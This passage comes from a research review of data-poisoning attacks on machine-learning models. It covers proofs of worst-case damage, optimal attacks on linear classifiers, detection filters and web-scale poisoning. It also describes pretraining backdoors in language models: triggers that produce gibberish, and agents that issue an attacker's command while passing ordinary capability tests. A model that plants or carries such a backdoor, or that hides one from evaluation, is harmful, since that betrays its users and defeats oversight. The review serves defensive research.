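The matching lower bound is that for every learner there is a distribution on which the error is at least $c\,\eta d$ or 1%, whichever is smaller, for some constant $c$. (The theorem as printed fixes the distribution before the learner, but a learner with the right answers built in would then make no mistakes on it.) The upper and lower bounds match only up to a constant factor, and Hanneke and colleagues describe the gap between the constants as large.

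Hanneke and colleagues prove that when no rule fits the data perfectly, an attacker with a small budget can force any deterministic learner to an error about twice that of the best rule. Suppose the training data are 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, and the task is to predict one more toss. Without an attack, the best possible expected error is 50%. But an attacker who knows the result of that toss and may alter 1% of the training data can shift the count of heads by 100, which is twice its standard deviation. A learner that predicts the majority outcome is then wrong about 98% of the time.

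Earlier work left open whether randomness could help learners. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) settled this in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*. They showed that the lowest error randomised learners can achieve exceeds that of the best rule by order $\sqrt{\eta d}$, with upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors.

The coin example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the learner predicts heads with a probability that rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the share of heads goes from 40% to 60%. Altering 1% of the tosses then shifts that probability by at most 5 percentage points. Ignoring sampling noise, the error is never more than 7.5 points above the best possible, whatever the coin's bias. A more gradual slope would limit the attacker's influence further but make the learner less accurate on clean data, and spreading the rise over a range of width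 of order $\sqrt\eta$ balances the two effects. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the same guarantee is possible even if the attacker sees the learner's random bits before choosing the poison.

### The lethal dose conjecture

These bounds describe the hardest distribution for a whole set of rules. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) sought a limit for each task and each test input. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to predict an input accurately, no learner can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of size $N$. The attacker knows the clean distribution and may insert and remove examples. The conjecture covers only "plausible" learners, a condition chosen for each task to exclude learners that have the answer built in.

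In one proven case, examples from $k$ classes fall into $k$ obvious clusters, so the learner only has to match class names to clusters. With 100 classes, it needs on the order of 100 examples to see one from a given cluster. An attacker who swaps two class names alters about 2% of the data, and a learner that treats all names alike cannot detect the swap. The same scaling holds for $m$ inputs with unrelated labels, where the learner needs about $m$ examples and the attacker has to poison about $N/m$ of the $N$ training examples.

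Their third case, Gaussian classes, supports the conjecture less well than they suggest. They prove that $n$ is at least of order $k/\Delta$ and that poisoning a fraction of order $\Delta/k$ is enough. Here $\Delta$ is small if the test input is almost equally far from the two nearest class centres. The two expressions are reciprocals, but $k/\Delta$ is only a lower bound on $n$, and when $\Delta$ is small the learner needs on the order of $k/\Delta^2$ examples.

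A simpler example shows that this breaks the proportionality. Suppose an input has label A 51% of the time and label B otherwise, and the learner predicts the more common label.

| Share of A | Clean labels needed to be right 75% of the time ($n$) | Training set ($N$) | $N/n$ | Labels to change to overturn the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1,140 | 1 million | 880 | 10,000 |
| 50.1% | 114,000 | 100 million | 880 | 100,000 |

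No learner that treats the labels alike needs fewer clean examples than this one, yet it tolerates 11 times $N/n$ poisoned labels in the upper row and 114 times $N/n$ in the lower. This multiple grows without limit as the labels become more even, so the conjecture cannot hold with one constant for all tasks. It may hold where labels are nearly noise-free, but no general proof appears to have been published.

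The evidence is stronger for the half of the conjecture that favours defenders. If a learner is accurate with $n$ examples, a majority vote among $N/n$ separately trained copies tolerates a number of poisoned examples proportional to $N/n$. Wang and colleagues used this to improve Deep Partition Aggregation, with better data augmentation that let each copy learn from fewer images. This doubled the number of poisoned examples the defence was certified to tolerate on CIFAR-10, and more than tripled it on a set of traffic signs, at similar accuracy. These results show that data-efficient learners make good defences, but not whether another defence could do better.

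### The best attack on linear learners

Suya and colleagues (2023) ask what makes some datasets hard to poison. Their results cover only linear learners, so they again consider attacks on a known training procedure. But they describe the best attack for a whole data distribution as well as for a single training set.

Let $P$ be the clean distribution and $R(\theta)$ the model's error rate on it. For a training set $D_c$ of $n$ points drawn from $P$, a finite-sample optimal attack solves

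$$\max_{D_p \subseteq F,\; |D_p| \le \varepsilon n} R(\hat\theta), \qquad \hat\theta = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c\cup D_p} \ell(\theta;x,y) .$$

A distributional optimal attack replaces both datasets with distributions. The attacker picks a distribution $Q$ over the feasible set $F$ and a weight $\delta$:

$$\max_{Q,\; 0\le\delta\le\varepsilon} R(\theta_Q), \qquad \theta_Q = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + \delta\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] .$$

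The two maxima converge as the training set grows if the loss is strongly convex, small changes in parameters cause only small changes in error, and training loss reliably reflects loss on new data. Convergence may be slow. At the rate Suya and colleagues quote for linear models, halving the bound on the difference takes about 16 times as much data.

Using the whole budget is provably optimal if the attacker may add points that look like clean data. This gives an easy test: if an attack does less damage with a larger budget, it was not optimal.

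The best attack is known exactly for a one-dimensional problem. Two equally common classes follow normal distributions with the same spread $\sigma$, and poisoned points must lie between $-u$ and $u$. The learner uses the hinge loss, but its weight can only be $+1$ or $-1$, so it chooses only a direction and a threshold. Under mild conditions on $u$, some optimal attack places every poisoned point at $-u$ or $u$, with the label of the class on the opposite side. This attack reverses the learner's direction if possible and otherwise shifts the threshold as far as it can.

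For classes centred at $-1$ and 1 with $\sigma = 1$, the clean error is 15.87%. With 3% poison, the learner reverses direction only if $u$ is at least about 53, and its error then jumps to 84.1%. For smaller $u$, the best attack moves the threshold by 0.075 and raises the error to 15.93%. Increasing $u$ makes no difference until the reversal, because under the hinge loss a distant misclassified point pushes the threshold no harder than a near one.

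Fixing the size of the weight makes this learner look safer than a real one. An unregularised SVM could move its weight gradually through zero, and in the same example would reverse direction once $u$ passed about 33. Suya and colleagues leave the general case to future work.

The formula points to the same two properties as Suya and colleagues' upper bound from the clean model: classes that are far apart relative to their spread, and a narrow feasible set. To test this, they measured both properties along the clean model's weight vector, then compared them with the damage their four attacks did to undefended SVMs with 3% poison.

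| Dataset | Clean error | Largest increase, in points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ width of feasible set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

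Clean error predicts vulnerability poorly. Adult has by far the highest clean error, yet its error barely rises under attack. Filtered Enron, from which the researchers removed the 3% of points nearest the decision boundary, has the lowest clean error, but its error rises sharply under attack. The two ratios predict vulnerability much better, especially the one that uses the width of the feasible set.

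The evidence comes from only seven datasets, and five of them contain either handwritten digits or closely related Enron emails with near-identical ratios. Suya and colleagues computed the ratios only on test points that the clean model classified correctly, which matters a great deal for Adult. The increases come from known attacks, so a stronger attack could change the ranking. However, in a preliminary experiment on MNIST 1–7, gradually changing one factor while holding the other fixed also changed the damage gradually, which is some evidence that the relationship is causal.

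## What provable and practical attacks each give up

Attacks with proofs usually rely on a simpler objective, a simpler learner or a smaller model than attackers face in practice. Practical attacks reach far larger models, but they don't establish how much more damage another attack could do. Two studies demonstrate attacks without proofs. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, poisoned linear classifiers using a method that doesn't train a classifier. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents in the training text of language models with up to 13 billion parameters.

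The table compares the main families of attack.

| Family | What the attack optimises | Learner covered | Knowledge assumed | Computing cost | Largest model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact label attacks | The attacker's own goal | Squared-loss learners | All training data | One convex programme | Small linear models | Provably smallest change |
| Minimax duality | Training loss, as a stand-in | Convex learners with a fixed filter | Clean data, loss and filter | One worst-point search per poisoned point | Linear, 89,527 features | Almost no gap on two image datasets |
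| Model-targeted attacks | Distance to a chosen model | Convex learners | Clean data and loss | One retraining per poisoned point | Linear, hundreds of features | At most 16% more points than the lower bound on Adult |
| Global search | Clean loss or test error | Mostly linear models | All data, sometimes the random seed | Often over an hour | 58 parameters | Gaps of 4–78% on logistic regression |
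| Attacks on every learner | Chance of a chosen bad outcome | Any deterministic learner | Clean data | Many training runs | No limit in theory | 303 replacements in 10,000 raise a 1% chance to 99% |
| Gradient attacks | The attacker's goal, through approximate derivatives | Differentiable models | Data, and the network or a similar one | Hours to months | Over 10 million parameters | Up to 91% success on chosen CIFAR-10 images |
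| Density heuristic (Cinà and colleagues) | Density of the opposite class | Linear classifiers | A sample of similar data | About 11 seconds for 100 points | Linear, 3,072 features | On a par with slower bilevel attacks |
| Planted text (Souly and colleagues) | Nothing; researchers write the poison directly | Language models | Few or no details of training | A pretraining run per test | 13 billion parameters | 250 documents were enough |

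Proving an attack optimal takes longer as the attacker's choices multiply, because the solver has to rule out every other attack. A practical test covers one attack at a time, so the compute it needs depends mainly on the model. Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 language models to test three doses of one backdoor.

### Whether a guarantee makes an attack stronger

Poisoned points do the same damage whether or not they come with a proof of optimality, so it is more useful to compare the methods that find them. The evidence is mixed on whether methods with proofs find more damaging points than methods without them.

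The structure that permits a proof, such as having few parameters, can also make the search easier. In one of the Boston housing regressions, Moitra and Rohatgi's algorithm found a far smaller set of deletions than a greedy search did. But the decoy version of the minimax attack, which has a weaker guarantee than the original, did more damage on the Enron dataset.

Even an exact certificate shows that an attack is the strongest possible in practice only if the assumed objective, learner and feasible set all match the real situation.

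### A heuristic that never trains the model

Cinà and colleagues place poisoned points where one class is most crowded and give them the other class's label. The classes then overlap, so no linear boundary can separate them. To find the crowded region, the attack takes $m$ sample points $x_i$ from the class and maximises an estimate of their density,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^2}{h}\Big),$$

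where $h$ is the average distance between pairs of sample points. This involves no inner training problem, and the attacker needs neither the learner's training data nor its model.

Another shortcut reduces the number of unknowns by making each poisoned image a weighted sum of randomly chosen real images, so the attack adjusts only the weights. Fifteen weights were enough for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and 30 were enough for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values.

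Cinà and colleagues compared the heuristic with two older bilevel attacks, one designed for SVMs and one for logistic regression. They used pairs of classes with 300 or 400 clean training images. The heuristic did comparable damage, and sometimes more when regularisation was weak. It was also much faster at producing enough poison to make up 20% of the training set:

| Learner and dataset | Heuristic | Bilevel attack |
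|---|---|---|
| SVM, MNIST | 11 seconds | 123–168 seconds |
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 11 seconds | 261–460 seconds |
| SVM, CIFAR-10 | 6–7 seconds | 40–116 seconds |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 7–9 seconds | 6,386–17,789 seconds |

The slowest bilevel attack took almost five hours. Some of that time may be due to the solver used, since Ipopt took under a second on most of Costa and colleagues' small logistic regression problems.

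Cinà and colleagues conclude that attacking a linear classifier does not require solving the bilevel problem exactly. But the older attacks they compared against don't solve it exactly either, because they follow gradients and may stop at local optima. The experiments therefore compare two lower bounds on the maximum damage, and both may be far below it.

The heuristic can do far worse than the best attack, even in a small example. Suppose a classifier has one parameter $\theta$, no regulariser and 100 clean points, half at $x = 1$ with the label $+1$ and half at $x = -1$ with the label $-1$. The attacker may add 25 points anywhere between $-5$ and 5, and the learner minimises the hinge loss. If the heuristic targets the positive class, it puts all 25 points at $x = 1$ with the label $-1$. The learner still learns $\theta = 1$ and classifies every clean point correctly. If the 25 points are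 at $x = 5$ instead, it learns $\theta = -0.2$ and gets every clean point wrong, because a misclassified point at 5 contributes a gradient five times as large as one at 1. Pixel limits rule out such distant points in images, which may partly explain why the heuristic did well there.

The heuristic's poisoned points are also easy to detect, because they cluster near the average of the class they imitate. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) built four filters based on this pattern in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*. One flags points that are unusually close to their neighbours, and another flags points that are too close to the average of the opposite class. Both caught every poisoned point on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and flagged no genuine ones. A third, which compares the labels of near and more distant neighbours, also caught every poisoned point on MNIST, but almost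 half the points it flagged were genuine.

The perfect scores come from favourable conditions. Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, which requires knowing which points are poisoned. Lower thresholds missed poison and higher ones flagged genuine data. Poison made up 20% of the training set, and the attacker did not try to evade the filters. Gulciftci and Gursoy leave attacks designed to evade them for future work.

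The neighbour filter would probably also catch some attacks with certificates. With 30% poison on MNIST-1-7, the minimax attack put most of its points around a single spot, so they would be unusually close together. Its certificate would still be correct, but only for the sphere and slab filters it was computed for.

### Poisoned data at web scale

Proofs take the attack budget as given. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker could get poisoned data into large datasets. They found that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images, and some earlier attacks had needed only that percentage. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they examined. They alerted the maintainers, and six of the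 datasets now follow their recommendation to check that downloaded content has not changed since it was collected.

They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. Organised attempts have since appeared. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group about poisoning AI systems had 46,000 followers in August 2026, and that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries can draw on current web pages, so the false summary is not evidence that anyone poisoned a training set.

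Text planted on the web also has to survive crawling and filtering before a model can learn from it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated this process for public comments and one openly documented filtering pipeline. They estimated that an attempt on a randomly chosen page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. At that rate, 250 poisoned documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which they consider feasible with automation.

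Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents could make language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. The same number worked at every size, even though larger models trained on proportionally more text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The researchers did not test whether this backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant.

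Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour through a full training process. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, kept all later training clean, and produced agents that run commands on a computer. With the most effective combination of poison and trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter one. A single try would succeed less often. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so standard capability tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

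Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. Their poison made models favour one company over a competitor. Before post-training, 0.1% poison increased this preference by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest model (65 million parameters) and their largest (1.3 billion). After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of the increase remained in the smallest model but only 2.6 in the largest. The two studies differ in the planted behaviour, the way the poison was written, the range of model sizes and the later training, so neither trend can safely be extended to much larger models.

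### Why a success sets neither a ceiling nor a minimum dose

A successful attack proves that the threat exists under the conditions of the experiment, but a better attack might do more damage with the same budget. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, an earlier way of writing the poison succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts, while the new one succeeded on 92.7% with the same model, trigger and dose. Someone who had tested only the earlier version might have concluded that clean post-training removes nearly all such backdoors. A better version may also exist for the second type of trigger, for which the best result was 10.5%.

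The minimum number of poisoned documents an attack needs is just as uncertain. The success with 250 documents proves that 250 is enough for that backdoor, but fewer might also be enough, even 100, because a different set of 100 documents might work where the tested one failed. Proving that more than 100 are needed would require showing that every possible set of 100 fails.

The number of poisoned documents an attack needs also depends on the behaviour it targets. Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents in one run with the second type of trigger, ten times the number that Souly and colleagues needed, but the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. A run with 20 times as many documents gave 0.8%, though the drop is probably noise because they trained only one model at each dose.

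Experiments at higher doses of poison might help predict the damage at lower ones. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) study how the poisoned share $\varepsilon$ affects a model's ability to predict clean text. They prove that if the training loss is smooth enough and has a well-behaved minimum, the damage is generally proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Poison moves the minimum by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, a small move increases it roughly in proportion to the square of that distance. For an estimated mean, replacing 1% of the data with points one unit away from the clean mean increases the squared error by 0.0001, and replacing 10% increases it by 0.01.

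Their language models did not follow this rule. The damage fitted a fractional power of $\varepsilon$, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. To explain how such exponents can arise, Halder and colleagues solved a ridge regression in which the data contains extreme values and the learner clips them. For one assumed frequency of extreme values, the exponent is 0.6 if the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, and 1.33 if data is plentiful. Cutting the poison to a hundredth would then cut the damage to about a sixteenth in the first case and to less than a four-hundredth in the second, whereas the square rule predicts a ten-thousandth.

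This theory is exact for one kind of poison, so it does not bound the damage from other kinds. Its connection to language models depends on a hypothesis about the curvature of the training loss.

### The argument over worst-case guarantees

The main argument for proofs is that an optimality gap bounds the damage an evaluation could have missed, while a failed attack is not evidence of safety. With 30% poison on MNIST-1-7 and the oracle filters in place, a better attack could have added at most about three percentage points to the test error, if the method's approximations hold. No such bound is available for the language models.

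Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that attackers who seek only maximum damage are unrealistic. A learner that detects the poison may discard the whole dataset, so a real attacker has to accept less damage to avoid detection. They also note that some regression methods have provable robustness guarantees, but that the assumptions behind these guarantees often fail when attackers try to avoid detection.

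An upper bound on the damage from every permitted attack also covers the stealthy ones, which answers part of this objection. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* similarly defends the full-knowledge assumption as a worst-case test of the model. But a worst-case bound may be pessimistic, which is a problem if it leads the learner to discard useful data or accept lower accuracy.

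Underestimating the attacker's budget is more serious, because the guarantee may be false. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that industrial training data often comes from sensors made by only a few suppliers. One vulnerability could let an attacker make small changes to a large share of the readings. A certificate for 3% poison would not cover that attack. Most of the regression defences they review also assume that the learner knows the poisoned fraction in advance.

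The strongest objection to proofs is that they cover only small models. Global search is already difficult with a few dozen parameters or six label flips. No certificate exists for a language model with billions of parameters, so the only direct evidence about such models comes from attacks people have tried.

### Which evidence suits which decision

One damaging attack that gets past a filter is enough to reject it, but approving it requires an upper bound on the damage any attack could do. The minimax method provides this bound for a linear classifier with a fixed filter. For a neural network, the best available test is usually an attack designed against that particular filter. Passing shows only that the filter works against the attacks tried, and thresholds tuned on one attack, like those of Gulciftci and Gursoy, may not work on another.

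Setting a limit on untrusted pretraining text is harder because no one has proved that any amount is safe. Practical results can at least show that a proposed limit is too high. They also suggest limiting the number of documents rather than the percentage of text. At the average document length that Souly and colleagues used, allowing 0.001% of the text to come from unverified sources would admit about 70 documents for their smallest model but about 1,500 for their largest, six times the number that planted a backdoor. A limit of 100 documents would be below that number but still not provably safe.

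A defender can decide whether to protect a data source without knowing the maximum possible damage. Carlini and colleagues could show that integrity checks were worthwhile because the attack cost $60 and the checks are cheap.

Proofs are most useful for auditing a regression, because the models are small and the question is precise. In the study of dictatorships and economic growth, the minimum number of deletions needed to reverse the result is between 29 and 110. An auditor who is confident that fewer than 29 records are fabricated can trust the sign of the result. If the auditor suspects 60, the evidence is inconclusive until someone finds a set of 60 or fewer records whose deletion reverses the result, or proves that no such set exists.
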